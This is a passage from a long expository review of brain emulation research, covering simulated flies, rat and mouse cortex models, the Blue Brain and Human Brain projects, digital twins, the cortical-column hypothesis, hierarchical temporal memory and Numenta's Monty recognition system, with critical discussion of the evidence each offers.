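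The program alternates between brain and body every 15 ms. Taste or dust in the virtual world activates the matching sensory neurons, the brain model runs, and the program reads the activity of a few descending and motor neurons. The team chose by hand what each one does:

| Neuron in the brain model | Command to the body |
|---|---|
| DNa01 and DNa02 | Turn |
| oDN1 | Walk forwards |
| Antennal descending neurons | Groom |
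| MN9 | Feed |

Ready-made controllers then produce the movements. Eon Systems compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The choice of neurons was reasonable, because experiments had already linked each of them to its behaviour. But most of the fly's 1,300 or so descending neurons have no influence on the simulated body, and the ability to walk comes from the controller. The visual activity was "somewhat 'decorative'" and barely affected what the simulated fly did. The company acknowledges that the demonstration doesn't prove that wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

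Accounts of how the fly learned to walk differ. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon joined the parts using deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error to earn a reward. Eon says it used slightly modified NeuroMechFly controllers, which had learned to imitate real flies, and chose the links by hand rather than training them. The accounts may partly overlap, because reinforcement learning is one way to teach imitation. Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the motion-vision study, pointed out that Eon had not published the specifics. Outsiders therefore could not check either account. Either way, the demonstration lacked a control with a shuffled brain.

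Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* criticised the viral posts about the demonstration and called for agreed definitions and measures of success. Those would help, but a standard like the four tests of evidence would already have ruled out the word "uploaded". The fly's brain model had passed a perturbation test without a body, and adding the body provided no new evidence about the brain.

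### The digital sphinx

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) responded to Eon in *The digital sphinx* by building a deliberately absurd animal, a virtual fly connected to the worm's 302 neurons. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a sensor for a leg's angle could send signals to a neuron for smell. A trained network then turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's legs.

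Brunton and colleagues trained this last network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for copying the leg movements of real flies. They did not train the worm's connections or its sensory inputs. The sphinx learned to walk like a fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues think the worm's wiring only supplies activity rich enough for the trained network to use, and that a randomly connected network would work as well.

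The experiment did not include a random or shuffled network, as one reviewer pointed out. Other reviewers noted that walking and a worm's wriggling are both rhythmic, so the worm's wiring may have contributed something useful, and that steering by sight might be much harder to teach the sphinx. These objections leave open why the sphinx walks, but a single case of the wrong brain producing the right walk is enough to show that realistic walking is weak evidence for a brain model.

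The sphinx does not exactly copy Eon's method, since Eon says it chose its links by hand. Turaga thought any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in Eon's way might still produce a walking fly. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, largely accepted the criticism. "I think it's fair to say that this is not a full blown copy," Shiu told The Transmitter, and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model instead. Videos from September 2026 of fly networks "playing" games need the same kind of control, because a trained layer between the network and the game could account for the play.

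### A brain and nerve cord without training

In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues avoided the sphinx's problem in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* by not training their model. It has 172,433 units and 35.7 million synapses, taken from a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, and it keeps Shiu's equations and values, including the 0.275 mV.

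They first tested the simulated brain without a body, on 15 pathways whose role in living flies is known, and wrote down the pass mark for each test before running it. They also ran each test on a rewired network, in which every neuron stayed excitatory or inhibitory and kept its numbers of inputs and outputs but was connected to random partners. Seven pathways passed, meaning that activity reached the target as expected in the original network but not in the rewired one. These included the pathways that start feeding when a fly tastes sugar, suppress it when the fly tastes something bitter, and trigger an escape when an object approaches.

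A pathway usually worked if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input synapses, and pathways that supplied 0.03% or less failed. Some failures had a clear biological cause. In a living fly, the giant fibre, a descending neuron that triggers take-off, drives a motor neuron partly through gap junctions. The map shows only 13 chemical synapses between them, too few for the pathway to work in the simulation. When Minnick and colleagues added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side, the pathway worked.

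Two of the seven passes are doubtful as evidence about behaviour. DNa02 and another steering neuron increased activity in the legs on the expected side, which was enough to pass. But stronger leg activity on one side turns the virtual body away from that side, whereas these neurons turn a real fly towards it. Living flies seem to steer with DNa02 by reducing activity on that side. A silent network has no activity to reduce, which is also a weakness of Shiu's model. With random background input, the effect went in the right direction but fell just short of the pass mark.

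Minnick and colleagues then put the network into NeuroMechFly and let it search for smells in nine walled arenas, which held 32 odour sources. Twenty flies with different random input tried each arena. The table gives the average number of sources a fly found.

| Condition | Sources found out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
| Rewired network | 5.80 (18%) |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 (11%) |
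| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 (7%) |

The rewired network received the same smells and had the same body, so this control is much better than anything in Eon's demonstration. The difference shows that the measured wiring contributes something. But a hand-written rule steers the fly, by comparing the smell at the left and right antennae and turning the fly towards the stronger side. The network supplies only a number called the valence, which sets how strongly the fly turns and, if it is negative, makes the fly turn away. Minnick and colleagues calculate the valence by subtracting the activity of the mushroom body output neurons that drive avoidance from the activity of those that drive approach.

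Another of their experiments shows that the task requires little of the network. In an arena with three sources behind a wall, a simulated fly with the measured wiring found all three, while one with the rewired network found 0.10 on average. When the researchers replaced the rewired network's valence with a constant of 1.44, the fly found 2.55. With the same constant, a fly without a mushroom body found all three. Much of the measured wiring's advantage in this task therefore comes from producing a steady positive valence, which the random wiring fails to do.

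They also recorded the leg commands from successful runs and replayed them in a fly that started facing 30° away. In an arena, the fly reached 2% of the sources with the replayed commands, compared with 94% when its senses were connected. This shows that the fly steers by feedback rather than following a fixed path, but so would any controller that steers by smell.

### Adding learning to the fly

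The virtual fly can also learn, which neither Shiu's model nor Eon's fly could do. A real fly learns to avoid a smell when dopamine weakens synapses from the mushroom body's main neurons, the Kenyon cells, onto its output neurons. Minnick and colleagues added a rule that weakens these synapses if the Kenyon cell and the output neuron are both active while a reinforcement signal is on. All 20 flies reached the source of the smell before training. Six rounds of training lowered the valence from 1.41 to −0.33, so the flies turned away and none reached the source.

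At first, however, flies that got the reinforcement without the smell avoided the smell just as much, so the avoidance did not come from learning about the smell. In the simulated brain, about two-thirds of the Kenyon cells kept firing whether or not there was a smell, so their synapses weakened either way. In a living fly, a smell activates only 5 to 10% of these cells.

The excess activity came mostly from one class of excitatory neurons in the first relay station for smell. In the fly, these cells work partly through electrical synapses, but the model treats their chemical synapses as if they were at full strength. Minnick and colleagues reduced the cells' output to 15% of its original strength, the largest value they tried that met a target set in advance. In tests without the body, a smell then activated about 7% of the Kenyon cells. With this change, none of the 20 flies trained with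 the smell reached its source afterwards, while all 20 that received only the reinforcement still did.

This is an advance on a network with fixed synapses, but the researchers supplied much of what the simulated fly needed to learn. They chose when to send the reinforcement and which synapses could change, and they had to correct the strength of one class of cell before the learning was specific to the smell. The map may also undercount the synapses involved. It gives each Kenyon cell about 37 outgoing connections on average, compared with about 200 in an earlier map of a whole fly brain.

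Minnick and colleagues suggest a test of their explanation in living flies. If learning is unspecific because Kenyon cells fire without a smell, then flies whose Kenyon cells do this should come to avoid smells after reinforcement that was never paired with one.

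## What came of simulating pieces of mammalian cortex?

The fly models start from a wiring diagram, but no one had one for a useful piece of mammalian cortex in 2005, when Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), launched the Blue Brain Project with IBM. He planned to simulate a piece of rat cortex in full biological detail and work up to whole brains. He thought researchers could do this without first measuring every connection. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, he compares the brain to a puzzle in which each known piece helps to place others, and estimates that mapping about 1% of it would let a program predict the rest.

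### Filling in the missing measurements

The first major result took ten years. Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, modelled 0.29 cubic millimetres of a two-week-old rat's cortex, from the area that handles touch on the hind leg. The block contains about 31,000 neurons, and the team built it in four steps:

1. **Shapes.** They stained neurons in slices of tissue and traced 1,009 of them in three dimensions. Software regrew the branches that the slicing had cut off, then made varied copies by altering the angles and lengths of branches. The neurons fell into 55 types by shape.
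2. **Positions.** They filled a virtual block with these cells, using measured densities and proportions for each layer.
3. **Wiring.** A program found every place where an axon passed close enough to a dendrite to form a synapse, about 638 million in all. It then deleted 94% of them, first at random, then by removing connections with too few contacts, then at random again. It stopped when the spacing of synapses along the axons and the chance that two cells connect matched measurements. About 37 million synapses remained.
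4. **Electrical behaviour.** Each neuron became a compartment model with up to 13 types of ion channel, fitted to recordings. Synapses that no one had recorded took their properties from similar ones.

The program predicted the properties of 1,941 kinds of connection between cell types, most of which no one had studied, and its predictions matched the existing measurements. It also revealed that published counts of 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre were too low to account for the known number of synapses, so the team counted again and found about 109,000.

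These successes concern averages. The method estimates how many synapses one type of cell forms on another, but not which individual cells connect in a particular rat. Markram and colleagues generated 42 versions of the block, each wired differently. If a rat's memories depend on which of its neurons connect and how strongly, a block built this way cannot contain them.

### The activity that emerged

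The virtual tissue behaved differently depending on the calcium level around the cells, which affects how likely a spike is to release transmitter. At 2 millimoles per litre, the usual level in experiments on brain slices, the neurons fired together in slow bursts. At about 1 millimole per litre, close to the level in a living brain, the bursts disappeared and the cells fired irregularly. Lowering the calcium shifted the balance towards inhibition because inhibitory and excitatory synapses differ in their sensitivity to it. The researchers then recorded from real slices at both levels and saw the same change. The simulation had predicted the effect of a perturbation, but changing the calcium affects all the tissue at once, so the result reveals little about what any one neuron causes.

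They also repeated published experiments on living animals without adjusting the model to fit their results. In living cortex some neurons, called "choristers", fire when their neighbours do, while "soloists" fire independently. The model produced both, though with somewhat too many choristers. To imitate the flick of a whisker, the team sent one pulse through 60 input fibres. As in living rats, most neurons responded within 10 to 20 milliseconds and inhibitory cells generally responded first, but fewer cells reduced their firing than in the animals.

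The paper describes these results as obtained "without parameter tuning", which is slightly generous. The team ran the tests near the calcium level where the tissue switches between its two kinds of activity, and several of the matches disappeared further from that level. Still, choosing one setting is very little tuning for a model with so many parts.

### What would count as success?

IBM researchers led by Dharmendra Modha built a rival simulation that used much simpler neurons and had 1.6 billion of them by 2009. Markram accused Modha of fakery. In Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung replied that the accusation cast doubt on Markram's work too, because anyone can solve a huge number of equations and call the result a brain. Seung thought Blue Brain's potentially fatal flaw was its lack of a well-defined criterion for success.

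Christof Koch and Michael Buice proposed a test for such simulations in a 2015 commentary in *Cell*, the journal that published the rat model. In their "Biological Imitation Game", based on Alan Turing's test for machines, an observer receives responses to the same inputs from the simulation and from real tissue, and tries to tell which is which. The game would show whether a model is a good copy of a piece of tissue, but not whether the piece does anything intelligent, because an isolated block of cortex has no task to perform.

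Bownds (2015) called the static reconstruction a waste of money because real neurons keep growing and retracting their connections. Blue Brain later addressed part of this objection with a 2022 model that, according to the project's *Timeline and Achievements*, used a single set of parameters to reproduce how synapses between several kinds of pyramidal cell strengthen and weaken. The model describes a mechanism of learning in synapses, but it is a long way from a simulated cortex that learns a skill.

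### A ten-year forecast and a billion-euro project

In a 2009 TED talk, Markram said that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. By 2015 his project, Blue Brain, had published a simulated block with about one neuron for every 2.8 million in a human brain. In August 2019, just after the ten years had passed, it announced a first draft of the rules for how the 10 million neurons in a mouse's neocortex, one part of its brain, connect to each other.

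When Yong (2019) revisited the forecast, Markram said he had never meant the simulation to do much or to be an artificial intelligence. He wanted it to let scientists test hypotheses without using animals. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay objected that this was circular, because building a simulation good enough to test ideas about the brain would require those ideas to be very advanced already. Her objection is strong against a simulation of a finished brain but weaker against a partial model, since the calcium experiment taught researchers something even though the model was far from complete.

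By then Markram had proposed a much larger effort, the Human Brain Project, which was to integrate everything known about the human brain in one supercomputer simulation, from ion channels up to the mechanisms of conscious decisions. Neuroscientists got their first real chance to question him about it at a meeting in Bern in January 2012. One of them said "It's crap", Waldrop reports in *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism*. The European Commission still chose the project as one of its flagship programmes, with a plan to spend a billion euros over ten years from 2013.

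The conflict became public in July 2014, after the project's leaders cut a strand of cognitive neuroscience from the plans for the next phase. About 800 scientists signed an open letter that attacked the project's science and organisation and threatened a boycott. Nautilus' *The Big Problem with Big Science Ventures* (2015) reports that a mediation committee vindicated them in March 2015. The project replaced its small executive committee, and Scientific American reported that Markram had stopped attending internal meetings and was sending a representative.

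The project then focused on shared tools: brain atlases, simulation software, computers with brain-inspired chips, and a research platform called EBRAINS. A non-profit organisation, also called EBRAINS, took over the project's coordination from EPFL, a handover that Research Professional News' *EU’s €1 billion neuroscience initiative eyes future with leadership shift from Switzerland* describes as long planned. The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. By then it had dropped the goal of simulating a human brain, without achieving it.

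The flagship format explains much of this. A single memorable goal helps win a competition for a billion euros, but the money was also supposed to support neuroscience across Europe, and most European neuroscientists did not share the goal. Infrastructure was easier to agree on and deliver. The outcome is therefore better evidence about how to fund a field than about whether detailed simulation can work.

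### How Blue Brain closed

Blue Brain continued with Swiss funding, about 330 million francs by Markram's account, until the end of 2024. Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines the accomplished mission as overcoming most of the major obstacles to semi-automated reconstruction of model mouse brains and parts of rat and human brains. It says the models represent average tissue and are "not exact digital twins of a specific brain". The lobster circuits showed why such averages are risky. The Open Brain Institute, a non-profit that Markram and his wife Kamila founded in 2025, now provides the software and data for free.

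Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) describe the last large rat model in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*. It is a substantial advance on the 2015 model, covering eight neighbouring areas with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. The team also followed a stricter rule about fitting. Once they had set a value at one level, such as the strength of a synapse between two cells, they did not change it to improve the behaviour of the whole network. That left ten free parameters, all describing the input that the tissue would normally receive from the rest of the brain.

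With one setting of those ten, the model reproduced five laboratory experiments, two of which the team had used for calibration. Isbister and colleagues then rewired the inhibitory neurons to follow finer targeting rules, found in a real piece of mouse cortex, that the earlier method had missed. The inhibitory cells now inhibited each other more and needed more outside input to fire at realistic rates. Responses to stimuli grew stronger in the upper layers and weaker in the deeper ones.

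### Simpler neurons and larger networks

In 2014, Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published a model that reproduces some features of cortical activity without modelling individual neurons in detail. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of early sensory cortex with about 77,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. It divides them into eight populations, one excitatory and one inhibitory in each of four layers, and connects them at random with probabilities compiled from experiments. Although the neurons are identical, the populations settle into different firing rates, which resemble those recorded in living animals. In each layer, for example, the inhibitory cells fire faster than the excitatory ones. Computers can now run the model faster than real time.

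In 2020 Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, compared two versions of a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, each with about 230,000 neurons. One version had compartment models at its core, and the other was made entirely of point neurons. The two had almost the same wiring and matched recorded firing rates about equally well. But average firing rates are an easy test, and a model without dendrites can't be used to answer questions about them.

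In 2025 the institute scaled up to a whole mouse cortex, which it simulated with Tadashi Yamazaki's group in Tokyo on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) gives the simulation's size as almost ten million neurons in 86 connected regions. Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, and one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds to compute, according to GeekWire. Simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

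| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Type of neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potjans and Diesmann | 77,000 | 0.3 billion | 3,900 | Point |
| Markram and colleagues | 31,000 | 37 million | 1,200 | Compartment |
| Isbister and colleagues | 4.2 million | 13.2 billion | 3,100 | Compartment |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | Compartment |

All four networks are statistical reconstructions. The Fugaku model has fewer than a third of the 88 billion synapses that Blue Brain estimated for the mouse neocortex. Neulite, the program that ran it, used "perisomatic" neurons, which in the Allen Institute's models have active ion channels around the cell body but passive branches, so they leave out at least part of what dendrites compute.

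Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's side of the work, told GeekWire that the model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, and that adding them would take far more data than anyone has. He thinks a macaque's brain, with six billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku, but says that running a model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate. The run shows that computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a mouse's cortex.

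### A measured cubic millimetre and a digital twin

Isbister and colleagues borrowed from real wiring mapped by MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a programme funded by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. The sponsors hoped that the cortex's wiring would suggest better learning algorithms. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while it watched videos, then imaged the same tissue with electron microscopes. The results, published in 2025, cover a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software traced the cells, and by publication people had corrected only a small fraction of the axons.

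The programme also produced a very different kind of model, an artificial neural network that Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues (2025) trained to predict how neurons in the visual cortex respond to video. They trained it on about 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, with each animal's eye movements and running as inputs alongside the video. The network has a core shared by all the mice and a small final part for each animal's neurons, so adapting it to a new mouse takes little extra data. After training only on natural videos, it could predict responses to moving dots and noise patterns. Researchers call such a network a digital twin, because they can run any number of images through it and study its responses in place of the mouse's.

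The twin does something that no Blue Brain model can, which is to predict how a particular neuron in a particular mouse will respond to a particular film. But its units do not correspond to the cells and synapses that produce the response. Suppose that neuron A fires at twice the brightness s of a spot, and that neuron B adds up the brightness and A's activity:

A = 2s

B = s + A = 3s

A twin trained on these two neurons learns that B equals 3s and predicts perfectly for every spot. If an experimenter silences A, the real B drops to s, but the twin still predicts 3s because it contains no connection from A to B. Training on more films would not help, since B equals 3s in all of them. The missing information has to come from the wiring or from perturbations.

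By contrast, a detailed simulation lets a user cut the connection from A to B. But the strength of that connection is an estimate, so the predicted effect of cutting it may be wrong. The lobster and worm models show how easily such predictions can fail.

MICrONS makes it possible to combine the two. Zhuokun Ding and colleagues (2025) used the twin to work out what each neuron prefers to see, then checked the images to see which neurons connect. Neurons that prefer similar features connect more often than their physical closeness would predict. This links activity to wiring, but it doesn't show whether connected neurons come to share preferences or neurons with shared preferences come to connect.

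### A twin of the human brain

Stanford University plans to apply the predictive approach to humans. According to The Transmitter's *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026), its Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute will spend five years collecting about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each, and will train an AI model on the data. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding the project, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

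Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten research campaigns, each adding a domain of mental function to the model. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. One machine locates brain activity by measuring changes in blood oxygen and flow, and another times it by measuring magnetic fields. Neither can follow single cells, because a cubic millimetre of human cortex holds tens of thousands of neurons, so the model will be further from the brain's mechanisms than the mouse twin is.

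Stanford's model will not be a digital twin by the strict definition in IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains* (2026), which reserves the term for a copy of a single brain that can still learn and adapt. The project's stated purpose, according to Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026), is to speed up the detection and treatment of brain disorders, which is a more modest and more plausible aim. A model that predicts activity well could help with diagnosis even if it explains nothing about causes.

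### Does any of this lead to intelligence?

None of the detailed cortex models has learned a skill or performed a range of tasks. The nearest attempt came from another group, Guozhang Chen, Franz Scherr and Wolfgang Maass, who in 2022 used gradient descent to train the synapses of the point-neuron version of the Allen Institute's visual cortex model on several visual tasks. The network learned the tasks and was unusually robust to noise, so realistic wiring and cell types can support useful computation. But ordinary artificial networks are also trained by gradient descent, and they can already do these narrow tasks.

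These simulations do not seem to be limited by their scale. If they were, the larger ones should show at least the beginnings of behaviour that the smaller ones lack, but researchers have reported only more realistic activity. A whole-cortex model also lacks the thalamus, which relays most of the senses, and the deeper structures that help select actions and signal reward. Whether a much smaller piece of cortex would be enough depends on whether all columns run a common algorithm, as one theory holds.

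Markram now makes the claim he disowned in 2019. His company inait, which began work in 2018 and has raised $65 million, says it has worked out how the brain learns cause and effect. In the interview with The Innovator, Markram presents this as the basis of a brain-based AGI, with products first for forecasting, then for decision-making, then for robots. He describes the technology's abilities but gives no test results, and the 2015 and 2026 rat models don't provide any, because neither was built to learn.

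## Does the cortex repeat one algorithm that could be programmed?

The cortical-column approach depends on every part of the cortex running the same procedure. The argument for this goes back to the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle:

1. The cortex has much the same layers and circuits everywhere, whether an area handles touch, sight or language.
2. An area's function depends largely on its input, so one area can take over another sense's work.
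3. All areas therefore run one procedure, and vision, language and thought differ mainly in the data it receives.
4. Programmers could write that procedure down, and enough copies of it would be generally intelligent.

### How alike are the areas?

In 1957 Mountcastle recorded from single neurons in the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Neurons above and below each other responded to similar stimuli, and the responses changed abruptly about every half millimetre along the surface. He concluded that the tissue consisted of vertical columns. Physiologists then found columns in other areas, and in 1978 Mountcastle proposed the column as the basic unit of the whole cortex.

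Under the microscope, however, the columns have no visible borders. According to *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, Mountcastle responded by proposing a thinner unit, the minicolumn, whose cells he thought were more strongly connected up and down than sideways. Better methods later showed that minicolumns have no clear borders either. In one analysis, about 90% of the synapses reached neurons more than 100 micrometres from the minicolumn.

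Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed 50 years of research in *The cortical column: a structure without a function* (2005). They came to "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function" (quoted in *The life of the cortical column*). Their main example was the ocular dominance column, a strip of visual cortex that favours one eye. Some species have these columns and others don't, the columns vary even within a species, and no visual ability seems to depend on them. Other critics had suggested that columnar patterns arise only "as an incidental consequence of the rules of synapse formation" (quoted in *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids*).

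These objections are strong against the claim that the column is a separate module. They are weaker against the claim that the cortex repeats a common procedure, because that procedure could run across a continuous sheet. Convolution, for example, applies the same operation across an image without dividing it into blocks.

Cortical areas also differ in structure. The visual cortex has ocular dominance columns, the auditory cortex has bands of cells that combine input from the two ears in different ways, and a mouse's touch cortex has a cluster of cells, or barrel, for each whisker. But *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* reports that the cortex starts out as a fairly uniform layered sheet and that neural activity partly directs the formation of these features, so one set of growth rules with different inputs might produce some of the differences.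 Similar anatomy doesn't prove a common procedure either, since most of the simulated lobster circuits failed to produce the rhythm even though they all had the same few neurons and possible connections.

### What the rewired ferrets showed

The best-known evidence that cortical areas can take on each other's functions comes from surgery on newborn ferrets. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how researchers damaged a midbrain area that receives fibres from the eyes and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex.

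Researchers later trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to sights and sounds. The ferrets still recognised visual stimuli as visual after losing the normal visual relay in the thalamus. They lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, so the auditory cortex had been processing visual input.

*Against cortical reorganisation* accepts this result but disputes what it implies. The ferrets only had to detect a visual stimulus, which any area that can pick out a signal might be able to do. The test did not require them to analyse the angles of edges, which normal visual cortex does. The surgery also took place in newborns, before fibres from the thalamus had reached their targets in the cortex, so the result is weak evidence about adults.

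The ferret experiments can't provide evidence about language, and they did not test other abilities that thought requires. Bennett (2020), in *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit*, accepted that columns are largely identical but noted that the leading theories had not explained how the circuits in a column hold a sequence in working memory. The best support for a common procedure may come from engineering. Transformers repeat one type of block many times, and developers train them on text, images and sound. One general learning procedure can therefore handle very different data, although the cortex may use a different one.

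### Hierarchical temporal memory

Jeff Hawkins founded the company Numenta to find the cortex's procedure and turn it into software. In an early version, which George and Hawkins (2009) described in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits*, units recognised patterns and sequences and exchanged probabilities. The later version of hierarchical temporal memory (HTM) uses simple cells that learn to predict their next input. *Enhancing Biologically Inspired Hierarchical Temporal Memory with Hardware-Accelerated Reflex Memory* (2025) illustrates it with the sentence "boys eat many cakes":

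1. Each word activates a small, fixed set of minicolumns, each of which contains several cells.
2. If no cell in an active minicolumn predicted the word, all of its cells fire. If some did, only those cells fire.
3. Cells that fire prepare the cells they connect to, which is the network's prediction of the next word.
4. When a prediction proves correct, the connections behind it grow stronger.

Suppose the network also learns "girls eat many pies". The word "many" activates the same minicolumns in both sentences, but different cells within them, so the network can predict "cakes" in one sentence and "pies" in the other. If "many" activates three minicolumns of four cells each, and one cell fires in each minicolumn, there are 4³ = 64 ways to represent the word in different contexts.

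The same mechanism can detect unusual events in a stream of data. The program calculates

anomaly score = 1 − (active minicolumns that were predicted) / (all active minicolumns)

If 40 minicolumns are active and the network predicted 30 of them, the score is 0.25. The program then estimates how unusual the recent scores are for that stream, since some streams are always hard to predict.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics* (2016) reports that HTM had the best results on the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark. On the benchmark's public scoreboard, HTM scored about 70 out of 100 and a detector from Twitter scored about 47. Numenta designed the benchmark, which rewards early detection in a continuous stream, so the test suited HTM's strengths. *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model* (2015) compared HTM with several other methods, including the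 LSTM, a standard network for sequences at the time. HTM was about as accurate and could keep learning as data arrived. Researchers still use it in systems that monitor data streams. HTM and language models both learn by predicting the next item in a sequence, but HTM has not led to anything like a language model.

### Columns that learn whole objects

HTM's sequence memory doesn't suit touch very well. What a finger feels next depends on where it moves, so the same cup can produce many different sequences. In *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure* (2017), Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui proposed that each column also receives the position of its patch of skin or retina relative to the object. The column can then learn which feature is at which location, whatever the order of touches.

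This became the Thousand Brains theory. Hawkins thinks every column learns models of whole objects, so thousands of columns may each have a model of a cup. On the usual view, low areas of the brain's visual hierarchy detect edges, and only high areas recognise objects. Each of Hawkins's models uses a reference frame, a set of coordinates attached to the object. *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* (Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the coordinates come from cells like the grid cells that track an animal's position in a room. In this proposal, one of the column's lower layers represents the location, a middle layer represents the feature at that location, and an upper layer represents the object.

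Columns that receive touch input from different parts of the same object can recognise it faster by voting. Suppose a person puts three fingertips on an unseen mug. Finger A feels a rim, finger B feels a smooth wall 6 cm below A, and finger C feels a thin bar 3 cm out from B. Each finger's column has learned four objects.

| Object | Rim at A? | Wall at B? | Bar at C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Yes | Yes | Yes, the handle |
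| Drinking glass | Yes | Yes | No, empty air |
| Bowl, 4 cm deep | Yes | No, below the bowl | No |
| Spoon | No | No | Yes, the handle |

No finger can identify the mug alone, because A and B could each be touching any of three objects and C either of two. But if A were on the rim of a bowl, B would be 6 cm below that rim, where the bowl has no surface, so B's position rules out A's vote for a bowl. Only the mug fits all three fingers. One finger could also identify the mug by touching the rim, moving down 6 cm and then moving out 3 cm, but it would need three touches.

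Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, add that the thalamus rotates incoming signals to match the object's orientation, and that connections between areas let columns learn objects made of other objects, such as a mug with a logo. They cite recordings in which some neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex kept their preferred edge orientation when the monkey was tilted. These recordings fit the proposal but fall far short of showing that a column stores a model of a mug. Hawkins and colleagues also acknowledge that findings about the connections differ by species, sense and method.

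### What Monty can recognise

Monty, named after Mountcastle, is the first program to implement the theory. Numenta's Thousand Brains Project developed it and Numenta made the project an independent non-profit in January 2025. In Monty, a program called a learning module stands in for a column. It sees or touches one small patch at a time and keeps a list of hypotheses, each consisting of an object, an orientation, a location on the object and a score. After the sensor moves by v, the location x in each hypothesis changes to

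x + R⁻¹v

R is the object's orientation in that hypothesis. Moving the sensor 3 cm to the right takes it round the wall of an upright mug, but towards the rim of a mug that has fallen over to the right. The module then compares what it senses with the model at the new location. Mismatches in shape lower the score but those in colour do not, so Monty can recognise objects in unfamiliar colours.

In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested Monty in simulation on 77 household objects from YCB, a standard robotics collection. During learning, they showed Monty each object in 14 orientations and supplied its name and orientation.

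| Test condition | Objects identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Orientations from learning | 98.6% |
| Noisy sensors | 95.1% |
| New orientations | 93.0% |
| New orientations and noise | 88.1% |
| The same, with every surface sensed as blue | 73.1% |

Voting greatly reduced the number of movements Monty needed, without much change in accuracy. After learning from one view of each object, Monty was right about 50% of the time, compared with 1.3% for guessing. A vision transformer, a network that processes pictures, reached about 30% when trained from scratch on the same views. A version first trained on 14 million images recognised objects about as well as Monty but was much worse at judging their orientation.

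When Monty learned the objects one after another, it forgot little, whereas the transformer largely overwrote what it had learned. This is partly because Monty stores each new object separately, which also makes the computation needed for recognition grow in proportion to the number of stored objects.

Monty's training took about 34,000 times fewer arithmetic operations than training the transformer from scratch, and 528 million times fewer if the transformer's pretraining on 14 million images is included. The second comparison is less useful because the pretrained network had also learned thousands of other categories. Leadholm and colleagues do not claim that Monty is better than all other systems. The transformer was not specialised for orientation, and networks that are do much better. On the BOP leaderboard, which uses photographs of YCB objects, NVIDIA's FoundationPose had an average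 recall of 0.88 in 2023. Recall is the share of poses that a program gets right, here averaged over several limits on the error. The tasks differ too much to compare this score directly with Monty's.

Monty did less well outside the standard tests. The Thousand Brains Project's *Benchmark Experiments* reports 72.9% accuracy on tablet-camera images of 12 objects, and 35–44% when the lighting was poor or too bright, a hand covered part of the object, or another object stood beside it. In tests with ten objects, when researchers swapped the object without signaling the change to the program, accuracy was 6–12%, about chance. The project expected such results until Monty could form new hypotheses, a capability it worked on later in 2025.

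An outside test has since confirmed much of Monty's performance and exposed a limit. In *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, Goria (2026) ran Monty in a different simulator, where it identified 220 of 231 objects in familiar orientations and about 201 of 231 with noise and new orientations. Goria then gave it four boxes that looked and felt identical, each with a weight hidden in a different place. Monty scored 25%, the level of chance, because it only models objects at rest. After Goria added the laws of motion and let Monty watch three throws of each box, it scored 79%.

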